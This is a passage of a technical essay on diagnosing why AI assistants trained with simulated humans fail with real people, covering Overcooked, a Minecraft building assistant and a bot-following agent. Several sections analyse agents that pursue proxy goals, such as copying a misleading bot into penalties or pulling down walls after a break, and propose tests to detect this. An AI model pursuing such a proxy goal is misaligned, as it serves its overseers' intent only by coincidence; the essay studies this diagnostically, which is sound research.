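| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Gap | With added states: self-play / cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
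| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap in Overcooked. This is clearly right for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. The gap fell by 58 percent in Counter Circuit and by only 40 percent in Coordination Ring. The 40 percent figure understates how much the agents improved with strangers, because they also improved with copies of themselves. Their score with strangers doubled, and no pairing failed completely any more.

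The experiment has two limitations. All ten agents drew on the same buffer, which might have pushed them towards similar habits even though they never trained together. All the pairs were also made up of agents, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gap with people comes from state coverage.

People may well create stranger states than other agents do. When Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll's group had put online, the agents struggled even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. If a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stop in a corner or repeatedly put down and pick up an onion, although it had all the skills it needed to go on cooking. The table shows a cross-play gap of only 2 points for that kitchen. It covers different agents, so the comparison is loose, but a small gap in cross-play does not guarantee competence with people.

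### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues use a simple game to show that an apparent failure to coordinate can be due entirely to coverage. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Her press lights one of 2N bulbs, and Bob has to name the animal from the bulb. Pressing button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog, so an even number means a cat and an odd number means a dog, whichever button she presses. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

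Ten pairs learned the game by self-play. Each pair did well, but the players failed when the researchers swapped partners. Suppose a pair has settled on button 3, so its Bob has only learned about bulbs 6 and 7. If a new Alice presses button 8, bulb 16 or 17 lights up, and Bob hasn't learned how to respond. But a Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner, because it had seen all the bulbs and didn't need to agree with Alice on a button.

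### Incompatible conventions

Wider coverage doesn't help when two partners have settled on different *conventions*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) defines these as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. If the bulb in the Button Game had shown only which button Alice pressed, she and Bob would have needed a convention, such as button 1 for a cat. Even if Bob knew every bulb, he could still have learned the opposite code.

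Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens around this problem. The recipe varies, and in some kitchens only one cook can see which dish to make. In the "grounded coordination" kitchens, that cook can give up points to press a button that shows the other cook the recipe. Self-play agents avoid losing those points by developing private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. In the simpler of these kitchens, they scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with partners they hadn't trained with (scores can be negative because a wrong dish loses points). Adding states raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17, and made no real difference in the more complex kitchen.

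The one partial exception was a kitchen where the informed cook reveals the recipe by starting to cook it. There, added states cut the gap from 138 to 54. This makes sense because an onion in the pot is evidence of onion soup even without an agreement, whereas an onion on the middle counter tells the other cook little unless they have agreed what it means.

Conventions can clash even when agents have no hidden information. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid, see everything, and have to reach four different destinations. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with strangers. All of them could walk to a destination, but there are 24 ways to assign four destinations to four agents, and each training run had settled on its own assignment. Agents trained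 with partners that avoided certain states, and so took other routes, scored 957 with strangers. Overcooked's kitchens mostly have only a few good strategies, which is probably why coverage matters so much there.

Researchers have since run versions of the experiment that Carroll and colleagues proposed. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents purely by self-play, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Real people scored higher with these agents than with population-trained ones. So training in varied states can help agents work with people as well as with other agents.

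However, training in varied environments doesn't always remove conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested it in a game where two agents have to meet at one of two places. The agents coped well when the places moved, but did worse when the partner was new. When both changed at once, they earned about half as much as agents that had practised with varied places and varied partners. Agents trained with both kinds of variety also did best when playing with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens.

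A clash of conventions doesn't belong to just one of the three explanations of failure. It depends on what the convention was for:

- If it settles who does what, as with the four destinations, the agent has the right goal and knows what it is. It has lost the ability to pursue that goal with this partner, even though each of its separate skills is intact.
- If it carries information about what the partner wants, the failure is a goal-inference error. A cook that takes the onion on the counter to mean tomato soup, and then makes excellent tomato soup, has misread its partner.

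When self-play agents played with strangers in the new kitchens, they sometimes stalled completely and sometimes kept delivering the wrong dish. An agent can do either without having a wrong goal. Training from more starting states alone won't fix either clash of conventions, because the agent needs partners with different conventions or some way to work out a new partner's convention during play.

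### Why a score with a cloned human can mislead

Before recruiting people, researchers usually test agents with a simulated human cloned from recordings of real people. This works badly for agents that also trained with such a clone. The two clones may come from different recordings, but the same method produced both, so they are likely to share oddities that real people lack.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. They use a model that compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers describing a player's style, then predicts the player's moves from those numbers and the game so far. Drawing new numbers creates a new partner, so the assistant can play with a different one in every episode. In the best version, they first train the model on games between simulated agents, then use a few dozen human games to tune it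 and to shift the draws towards human styles.

With a proxy human, this method showed no great advantage over ordinary training with a cloned human. With real people in Counter Circuit, it scored 91.1 against 53.5, a 70 percent improvement that a developer relying on the proxy would have missed. In a second, more complex kitchen, the scores with people were 93.1 and 85.3. That difference is not statistically significant, so the proxy was not misleading there.

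The same study is a reason for caution about Fictitious Co-Play, which scored 26.2 with people in Counter Circuit. That is about half the score of training with a cloned human, although Strouse and colleagues had found Fictitious Co-Play better overall. Liang and colleagues used 8 self-play agents to make its partners instead of 32, which may explain part of the difference.

Clones also lose habits that people rarely show. Fukushima and Puphal measured this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints. For each card played, they calculated how likely the play was to fail if the player took every hint literally. Players who share conventions fail less often than this calculation predicts. When a colour hint had pointed to a card other than the one it touched, experienced people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than predicted.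 A clone trained on 1,700 human games showed no such advantage, though it had learned the most common convention well. Clones of an artificial player became more faithful with more data, so a human clone trained on more games might keep the rare conventions too.

An assistant could therefore score well with a clone without ever facing the moments in which people depend on an unusual signal.

### The restart test

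These experiments suggest a test that a developer can run on an assistant that has failed with real people. The test combines the recorded starting states used by Knott and colleagues with the familiar partner used by Gessler and colleagues, though nobody seems to have published it in this form.

1. Record sessions with real people and save the full state at regular intervals. Include moments before things went wrong, because later states may be a result of the failure. If possible, give each person a goal to work towards, so that the goal is known.
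2. Restart the assistant in these states with its familiar partner, the human model from training. Give the human model the goal that the real person had.
3. From the same states, run the human model with an idle assistant that does nothing and with one that acts at random.
4. Train a reference assistant from these states with the same human model, to find out how much help is possible.

The idle baseline matters because the human model may finish most of the work alone. A useful measure of the assistant's contribution is

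K = (S_assistant − S_idle) / (S_reference − S_idle)

where each S is an average score from the same states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human model earns 40 points with an idle assistant, 100 with the reference and 46 with the assistant under test. Then K is 0.1. If K is 0.9 when the assistant starts in states from its own training, it has lost most of its usefulness in the states that people create.

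An assistant can also score lower than an idle one. Clumsiness may be enough to explain this, since a cook who stands in a doorway does more harm than one who stays in a corner. The random baseline measures how much harm aimless activity does. A score far below that baseline is hard to reach by accident, and is a reason to look for a wrong goal or a misreading.

Many assistants remember the session so far, so the developer has to decide what they should remember at the restart. In the house example, suppose the assistant restarts with a blank memory just after the person has knocked a window into the finished front wall. It sees a hole in the wall but doesn't know how the hole got there. It can cope with the state itself if it sensibly starts on the side wall, but not if it fills the hole, opens it and fills it again.

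Then the developer restarts it in the same state but first feeds it the recorded session, including the moment when the block broke. If it now pulls down the top row, the history made the difference. It may have misread the break as evidence about the plan, or it may be pursuing the goal of keeping walls below the last break. The restart can't tell which. (A blank memory halfway through a house is itself unusual, so the developer should also try blank restarts in states from ordinary training.)

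| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| K is low with a blank memory, and the assistant's actions serve no recognisable goal | Lost ability in the states that people create |
| K is low with a blank memory, but the assistant efficiently brings about something else | A wrong goal that the state alone is enough to reveal |
| K is high with a blank memory and low after the recorded session | A misreading, a wrong goal, or a network that breaks down on unfamiliar histories |
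| K is high both ways, but the assistant does badly with the person | A clash of conventions, or a misreading or wrong goal that shows only in response to what the person does next |
| K is high both ways, and the person also scores low with other capable partners | A slower or less skilled person, not a fault in the assistant |

A weakness of the test is that the human model may also perform poorly in these states. Knott and colleagues' cloned humans passed only 21 percent of the state tests. If even the reference assistant can't achieve much more than an idle one, K is not very informative. The developer then needs a more robust partner, such as a planner, or state tests in which the right action doesn't depend on the partner.

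### Brief tuning

A short period of extra training gives a second line of evidence. Shah and colleagues use quick tuning as their criterion, but it can't by itself distinguish a stuck assistant from one with a wrong goal. Tuning two copies of the assistant in different ways is more informative.

One copy of the assistant trains with its familiar partner, starting from states that real people created. The other starts from the usual states but trains with a partner model that the developer has tuned on recordings of people. Both copies train for the same small number of episodes, then work with people who did not appear in the recordings. For comparison, the developer trains a new assistant from scratch under each of these two setups.

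If practice in new states is enough to restore the assistant's performance, the problem was lost ability from too little practice in those states. If only the human-like partner helps, the problem is in how the assistant responds to people, which could mean a clash of conventions, a goal-inference error or a wrong goal. If neither copy improves faster than an assistant trained from scratch, the assistant probably never had the ability. The developer should first check that the tuned partner resembles people, though, because a poor one would give the same result.

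Recordings are usually scarce, and a partner model can easily overfit to them. Liang and colleagues suspected overfitting when retuning their whole model on 11 games gave weaker results than retuning only the part that predicts moves. For chat assistants, a developer can also swap one user simulator for another, which is cheaper than recruiting people.

The final comparison still needs real people, who improve with practice. About half of Liang's participants called themselves novices at Overcooked, and scores rose as they played more games. If everyone plays with the original assistant first and the tuned one second, the tuned one will look better even if the tuning did nothing, so the order should be random. People also compensate for a bad partner by stepping aside or doing all the work themselves. The developer should therefore look at what the assistant contributed as well as the team's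 score, and ask people how frustrating it was to work with.

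## Testing whether the assistant misreads the person

An assistant that has lost no ability can still build the wrong house if it misreads a real person by assuming they have the simulated person's habits. The obvious way to tell this goal-inference error from a wrong goal is to show the assistant the person's goal and see whether it then behaves correctly.

### A wall of uncertain height

Suppose a person is building a wall that is equally likely to be short or tall. The human model often pauses if it wants a short wall, because it has less left to do, and rarely pauses if it wants a tall one. Real people stop to think in either case. The probabilities of a pause at each step, invented for this example, are:

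| | Short wall wanted | Tall wall wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Human model | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Real people | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The assistant watches ten steps and counts five pauses. If it treats the steps as independent, it compares

short wall: 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.000105

tall wall: 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0000059

The first number is about 18 times the second, so the assistant is 94.7 percent sure the person wants the short wall. An observer who knew how real people behave would compare 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ with 0.5⁵ × 0.5⁵ and put the short wall at 45 percent. The assistant calculates correctly and builds well, but it finishes a neat short wall and starts on the roof when the person more likely wanted a tall one.

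Watching for longer makes the misreading worse. After twenty steps with ten pauses, the assistant assigns a 99.7 percent probability to the person wanting a short wall. Under the human model, each pause multiplies the odds of a short wall by 8, and each step without a pause multiplies them by 2/9. The odds therefore tend to rise whenever someone pauses in more than about 42 percent of steps, and real people pause that often whichever wall they want.

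In the long run, this kind of inference settles on the goal whose predicted behaviour has the smallest KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour. A real person who wants a tall wall pauses half the time. The divergence between that behaviour and the human model's is 0.22 for a short wall and 0.51 for a tall one, so the assistant wrongly concludes that the person wants a short wall. Even an observer with the right probabilities would typically need about 140 steps to become 95 percent sure of the tall wall, because real people's pauses carry little information.

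### How wrong a human model can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied a simpler setting in which a learner watches a person act alone and picks the reward that makes the person's actions most likely under an assumed model of human behavior.

The first theorem shows that for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human who differs from the assumed model by as little as you like, yet leads the learner to a badly wrong reward, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a human who behaves just as the model predicts, except that when they have one particular goal, they strongly favour the demonstrated actions. From those actions, the learner infers a different goal. The human's policy remains close to the model's overall because the two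 differ only in tiny regions around the demonstrated actions.

Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely, and their second theorem gives a reassuring bound:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(real person ‖ human model)]

Here θ* is the true goal, written as one or more numbers, and θ̃ is the inferred one. If the KL divergence between person and model halves, so does the bound. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it must not become attractive again at a higher θ. Hong and colleagues found a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

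Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in a game where the player lands a spacecraft and the learner has to infer where the landing pad is. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumes they are skilled pilots could easily conclude from such a crash that the pad is nearer than it is. The researchers cloned the players' behaviour, then moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards the clone. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved, and a small model error never led to a badly wrong inference.

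This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The "real person" was a clone, the goal was a single number, and the human model improved by mixing in more and more of the right answer, which a developer doesn't usually have.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and that the distance between two sets of reward parameters can be small even when the rewards rank behaviour in opposite ways. They instead measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. Their learner observes the person's complete policy, so it does not lack data. Even so, an arbitrarily small mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions change the world,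 can produce an error of about 0.5. But a mistake of any size about β, the noise level in the Boltzmann model, does no harm.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a restricted set of goals might avoid some of them. House plans are one such set. The result for β also depends on seeing the whole policy. An assistant with the wrong β can be far too confident if it has seen only a few minutes of behaviour. Still, the contrast between β and the discount factor matters when choosing a human model, because it means the size of a model's error is a poor guide to the damage it does. The damage depends on whether the model is wrong about how behaviour differs from one goal to another.

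### A misreading that the person cannot correct

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which the wrong human model leaves the person helpless. A person and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks. Two are already in place, one on top of the other. Under plan A, both remaining blocks go at the side, and under plan B, one goes at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

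The robot assumes that people act as if they were building alone. Under this assumption, someone who wants A must start with a side block, while someone who wants B could start with either block. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, a side block raises it to 2b / (1 + b). With b = 0.3, that is 0.46, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person instead starts with the top block, the robot adds a side block and again completes B. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants A cannot get it.

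The suggested remedy is a robot that models people as choosing their moves partly to inform it. It infers that a side block means A, because someone who wanted B would signal this with the top block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works perfectly in games where each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. But the robot still relies on a model of how people behave, so a person who wants B but puts the side block down first, without thinking about the robot, gets A.

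Assistants that give advice in words could also learn from simulated users to misread people. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built simulated users who cook, tidy a flat or change phone settings while an assistant watches and advises. They told the low-skill users to ask often about the next step and the high-skill users to plan ahead on their own. An assistant trained with these users could learn to treat silence as a sign of skill, and might offer no help to a real beginner who doesn't like to ask.

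### Is a misreading a wrong goal?

The behavioural definitions count the misreading in the wall example as a wrong goal. This has some merit, because the person ends up with the same wall whether the assistant misread the pauses or has the goal of building short walls for people who pause. A neural network may also have no separate parts for beliefs and goals, in which case these could be two descriptions of the same network.

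An assistant faces the same difficulty when it tries to understand people. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, a blog post on assistance games (originally called CIRL), points out that many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it fit the same human behaviour. An assistant therefore cannot infer the goal from behaviour without further assumptions. If this is true of people's goals, it should also be true of assistants' goals.

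If we define a goal by what the assistant internally aims at, however, its goal is fine. It aims at whatever the person wants but has a false belief about what that is, just as a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug after a misdiagnosis is still trying to cure the patient.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two descriptions make different predictions. An assistant with a false belief about the person's goal should build the tall wall as soon as it learns that the person wants one, while one whose goal is to build short walls for people who pause should keep building short walls. The behavioural definitions could accommodate this difference if some of the new settings let the assistant see the person's goal. It therefore makes sense to treat misreading as a separate diagnosis, but only for an assistant that changes course when it learns the goal.

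### The reveal-the-goal test

The test needs sessions in which the developer knows what the person wanted, so the developer should give people a plan to follow.

1. Record the sessions and find the moments where the help went wrong.
2. Return the assistant to a point just before such a moment, with the recorded history in its memory, and show it the plan.
3. Compare its next few actions with what it did when the plan was hidden. Nobody has to play the person for this, because the first few actions are usually enough.
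4. Repeat the test with a false plan.

In the house example, the developer would return to the moment when the person knocked a window into the top row and show the assistant the plan. If the assistant then leaves the row standing, it misread the broken block the first time. If it pulls the row down anyway, it may have a wrong goal. If it tries to follow the plan and gets stuck, it lacks ability.

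The false plan shows whether the assistant uses what it sees. *TaskFrame* (2026) reports a similar experiment that changed only the instruction given to a trained game-playing agent. In four tasks that involved killing an animal or a monster, the agent succeeded 25 percent of the time with an empty instruction and 13 percent of the time with an instruction for a different task. So the instruction did affect the agent's behavior, but the agent still sometimes killed the target when instructed to do something else.

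An earlier experiment with people, reported in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), comes close to the full test. People worked with robots that anticipated their next goal. In one condition the robot always had the correct goal, and in the other it inferred the goal and was sometimes wrong. The difference between the two conditions shows how much imperfect inference hurts performance.

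Misreading causes only part of that loss. Suppose the tall wall needs one more row of ten blocks, and each block earns 1 point if the person wants it and loses 1 if not. After five pauses in ten steps, the assistant leaves the row out and scores 0. If it could see the plan, it would add the row in the 55 percent of cases where the person wants a tall wall, and would score 5.5 on average. An observer with correct beliefs who couldn't see the plan would always add the row and average only 1.0. Misreading therefore accounts for 1 point of the 5.5-point improvement. The other 4.5 points come from seeing the plan, which would help any assistant because pauses are weak evidence of what the person wants.

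If the assistant explicitly predicts the person's goal, a developer can separate the two by comparing its confidence with its accuracy. The developer collects the moments when the assistant was about 95 percent sure and counts how often it was right. An assistant that reads people well is right about 95 percent of the time. The assistant in the wall example would be right about 95 percent of the time with its human model but 45 percent with real people. A large drop like this is the clearest sign of a goal-inference error. An assistant that is rightly unsure needs a way to ask questions rather than a better human model.

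*NOPA* (2023) describes measurements that could help test for misreading. Its household helper infers which task someone is doing, such as setting the table, and the researchers scored the predicted goal against the true one throughout each task. They also compared how much the helper sped up the work when a built-in planner played the main role and when human players did, using the same ten episodes. Scoring the predictions separately for the planner and the people would show how much of any difference in speedup comes from misreading.

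The developer can also show the person what the assistant has inferred, so that the person can spot mistakes. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) tried this in a study that analysed 279 participants. Each participant walked to a work station while an agent guessed which one they were heading for and fetched the tool needed there. Seeing the agent's guess made people feel that they were collaborating better, but it didn't improve performance. A display like this may therefore be more useful for finding misreadings than for correcting them.

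All these tests assume that the person has a definite goal. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* criticises assistance games for assuming that people know what they want. Someone who is still deciding about the roof has no plan to reveal.

### AssistanceZero and its human models

The Minecraft building game is the best case for testing this diagnosis because it has a hidden goal, several human models and a study with real people. It is also difficult, with a site of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, over 20,000 possible actions for the assistant, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

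Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but it hardly helped when the plan was hidden. The simulated builder finished 70.8 percent of the house alone, using 200 actions. With the basic PPO assistant, the builder finished 71.6 percent using 203 actions, and the assistant contributed nothing. The best PPO version in the main comparison built 7.2 percent of the house, and only after the researchers rewarded it only for its own actions and gave it extra training in choosing the right blocks. They think PPO fails because an untrained assistant places mostly wrong blocks, so it learns to place almost none.

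This experiment compares agents trained separately with and without sight of the plan, so it only resembles a reveal-the-goal test. It shows that the hard part of this game is working out what to build. It doesn't show that the agent that couldn't see the plan misread real people, because that agent also failed with its own training partner.

AssistanceZero, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues developed instead, learns to predict the plan separately from learning to act. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. One neural network reads the history and has four outputs, or *heads*:

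- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every position on the site, the probability of each type of block in the plan.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

The assistant chooses an action by simulating possible futures. It picks its own action with the help of the policy head, samples the human's response from the human-action head, and uses the goal head to estimate how much reward the two actions would earn. When it reaches a situation it hasn't yet explored, it uses the value head to estimate the remaining reward. During training, the policy head learns to imitate the choices this search produces, and the goal head learns from the true plans.

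With the same simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27.0 percent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Its memory was essential. In a separate comparison, the full version contributed 25.2 percent, while a version without memory contributed −0.6 percent.

The goal head could also misread people. It learns which plans the human model was usually following when it produced a given history. If real people produce the same history while following different plans, the goal head will be wrong about them.

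Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight models of human behaviour. Two were reward maximisers, one trained with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were clones trained on recordings of 18 games played by five people. In half of the games the person played alone, and in the other half an experienced player acted as assistant. The other three were piKL models, which combine a clone with search. The prediction error below is cross-entropy on real people's actions, and lower is better.

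| Human model | Error: people alone | Error: people with an assistant | House finished after 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, games alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, games with an assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, games alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
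| piKL, games with an assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward maximisers build much faster than people and predict them very badly. The clones predict people best but build too slowly, probably because their small errors add up. The piKL models predict almost as well as the clones and build at close to human speed.

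The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward maximisers did worst. The researchers chose the assistant trained with the piKL model that was based on all the games.

Either misreading or lost ability could explain this pattern. An assistant used to a fast, near-perfect builder might take every hesitation as a sign that part of the house is finished, but it would also have had little practice on untidy, half-built sites. We can't tell which explanation is right from the prediction errors, because they are averages over all actions and don't show whether a model is wrong about the differences between people with different plans.

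### The study with real people

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an expert human assistant, and an assistant trained to imitate a human expert. The order varied, and nobody knew which assistant they were working with. None of the assistants could see the plan.

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. So an assistant trained entirely with a simulated human can be useful to real people, even when it has to infer a complicated goal from their actions.

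Participants particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. If they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones. In these cases it inferred the plan correctly, but the same behaviour goes wrong in the house example, where the person breaks a block to make a window. Participants would also have given this praise to an assistant whose only goal was to keep the walls below the last break.

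### Two traps in revealing the goal

Simply giving AssistanceZero the plan would not work as a reveal-the-goal test. The network design has an input for the plan, which the human models use, but the assistant was never given a plan during training, so it had no chance to learn what that input means. If it ignored the plan or behaved strangely, this would not be evidence of a wrong goal.

Training the assistant briefly with visible plans would teach it to use them, but could also change the goal the developer wants to identify. An assistant whose goal was to keep walls low would earn reward for following the plan, and might adopt that as its goal instead. It is safer to show the plan in a small share of episodes from the beginning of training. Even then, the assistant could learn to follow the plan when it is visible and keep walls low when it isn't. Passing the test is therefore good evidence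 that the assistant misread the person, but not proof.

Another option is the restart test, which reveals the goal through behaviour the assistant already understands by letting the human model take over with the person's plan. It detects lost ability well, but it can't distinguish a misreading from a wrong goal. With the human model, the last break marks the top of the wall, so an assistant that misreads the person and one with the wrong goal would both do the right thing.

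The other trap is to overwrite the goal head's prediction with the true plan and let the assistant search for the best action. This tests only the version of the assistant that plans with the prediction. AssistanceZero does just as well when it follows the policy head without search, building 27.3 percent of the house compared with 27.0 percent with search. The two heads are separate outputs of the same network, and the policy head doesn't take the goal head's prediction as an input, so overwriting that prediction doesn't change the policy head's output.

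The result is hard to interpret even for the version that searches. If the assistant now builds the right house, that is partly because the search calculates reward from whatever plan the developer inserted, so it doesn't show that the policy head favors actions that lead to the same goal. If the assistant still builds the wrong house, the policy and value heads may be responsible, since they still guide the search using the misread history. In the evaluations, the assistant tried only 20 futures for each action, which leaves the policy head a lot of influence.

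A better design would base every action on an explicit statement of the goal. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant that works this way. It receives an incomplete request for a picture, asks questions and writes a full description, which an image generator then uses to make the picture. The training reward is the share of the missing details that the assistant recovers from a simulated user. If the picture is wrong, the developer can read the description to see whether the assistant misunderstood the request or the generator made the error.

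This assistant also worked well with real people. In 456 sessions with 76 participants, it helped them match a reference picture more closely than the untrained version did, while asking fewer questions. One likely reason is that it asks in words, and a reply like "The car is red" means the same thing from a simulated user as from a real one. Actions such as pausing or breaking a block are harder to interpret because they can mean something different for every builder.

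### What the building study leaves undiagnosed

The human expert couldn't see the plan either, so the hidden goal alone doesn't explain the gap between 3.1 and 4.0. The expert may have been better at reading people, building on an untidy site, or staying out of the way. AssistanceZero may also have learned a proxy goal that mostly matched the plans. The ratings fit all of these explanations.

Two additional conditions would have helped test whether the assistant misread participants: showing the participant's plan to an assistant that had learned to use plans, and having participants work with assistants trained with different human models. All 16 participants worked with an AssistanceZero assistant trained with the same piKL model, so the finding that piKL models produce the best assistants comes only from tests with simulated people.

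If the researchers kept full recordings of the study, they could test for misreading without new participants. They could run the goal head on the recordings and compare its predictions at every step with the known plan each person worked from. If the goal head was confident and wrong much more often with people than with the piKL model, misreading would explain at least part of the gap. If it was just as reliable with people, the cause would more likely be how the assistant used its predictions.

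## Testing whether the assistant pursues a wrong goal

The building study leaves open whether AssistanceZero learned a proxy goal, because the researchers did not choose a partner that could distinguish a proxy goal from the plan. Shah and colleagues tested an agent with such a partner. The agent had trained beside a bot that was always right, and they paired it with one that was always wrong.

### The expert and the anti-expert

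Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained the agent in a simulated landscape dotted with coloured spheres. The agent had to visit the spheres in a hidden order that changed with each episode. Entering the right sphere earned 1 point and entering a wrong one lost 1, except that the first sphere always earned 1. During training, a scripted expert bot walked the right route, disappearing and reappearing at random. The agent earned nothing for following the bot, but following was the easiest way to find out the order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route once the bot had gone.

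Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an anti-expert, which always heads for a wrong sphere. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds with obstacles and five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far below a policy that moves at random, even though the agent receives its past rewards as input. An agent that followed the anti-expert into 20 spheres would score 1 − 19 = −18, whereas one that touched a single sphere and then stood still would score 1.

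The agent could still move around. It crossed the obstacles and followed the bot's route, and a score that low is hard to get by moving aimlessly. For contrast, Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map, an example of lost ability in this environment.

The agent may still have lacked one ability, since it could not solve the task without a bot present. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that a version trained only in small, flat worlds with four spheres eventually learned to find the order by trial and error, but the agent trained in worlds that kept getting harder never did. Shah and colleagues' definition of a wrong goal requires the agent to be capable of the intended one, and it is debatable whether an agent that can't discover the order alone meets this condition.

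But the agent didn't need to know the order to avoid the penalties, because it could have stopped entering spheres. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), the journal version of the work, Bhoopchand and colleagues report that an agent trained without any expert learned to avoid all the spheres. An inability to experiment explains why the agent didn't find the right order, but not why it kept entering wrong spheres.

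### Could the agent have been mistaken about the bot?

The agent works for its own points, so this is not an assistance game. But the hidden order corresponds to θ, and the bot's route is evidence about it. Perhaps the agent was pursuing points but made a goal-inference error by trusting the bot, which had never been wrong in training.

An agent like that should change its mind when the penalties arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts out 99.9 percent sure the bot is reliable. It expects a penalty at 5 percent of spheres if the bot is reliable and at every sphere if the bot is an anti-expert, so each penalty multiplies the odds of an anti-expert by 20. The agent should put the probability of an anti-expert at 29 percent after two penalties and 99 percent after four. However, no bot misled the agent in training, so it had no reason to learn this calculation and might have kept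 trusting the bot despite the evidence.

Another episode makes this explanation harder to believe. Bhoopchand and colleagues had the bot show the right order for 900 steps and then switch to a wrong one, and the agent followed it even though it had already visited the spheres in the right order. In a separate episode, the bot left after a correct demonstration and the agent continued along the right route alone, so it could probably have done the same here. If its goal was to score points, it must have concluded that the order had changed, which never happened in training, and then ignored the penalties as well. A goal of copying the bot explains the behaviour without either assumption. But the researchers plot only one episode of each kind, so we don't know how often the agent behaves this way.

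If no evidence could weaken the agent's trust in the bot, the agent would act the same as one whose goal is to copy the bot. Both agents would also need the same fix, which is to train with bots that are sometimes wrong.

In another episode, the bot showed a wrong order and left, and the agent kept repeating the wrong route alone, so its goal can't just be to stay close to the bot. It may be retracing the bot's path, or it may be visiting the spheres in the order the bot used. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate these possibilities, and suggest moving the spheres when the bot leaves while keeping the order the same. An agent that retraces the path would then walk to where the spheres used to be.

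Some unusual partners would not have exposed the problem. The agent also succeeded by following bots it had never met in training, whose movements were up to half random noise. These bots still headed for the right spheres, so an agent that copied them would have done the same thing as an agent whose goal was the right order.

### Situations that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define exactly which situations can expose a proxy goal. In one of their mazes, a mouse earns a point for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. They classify the levels of the game as follows:

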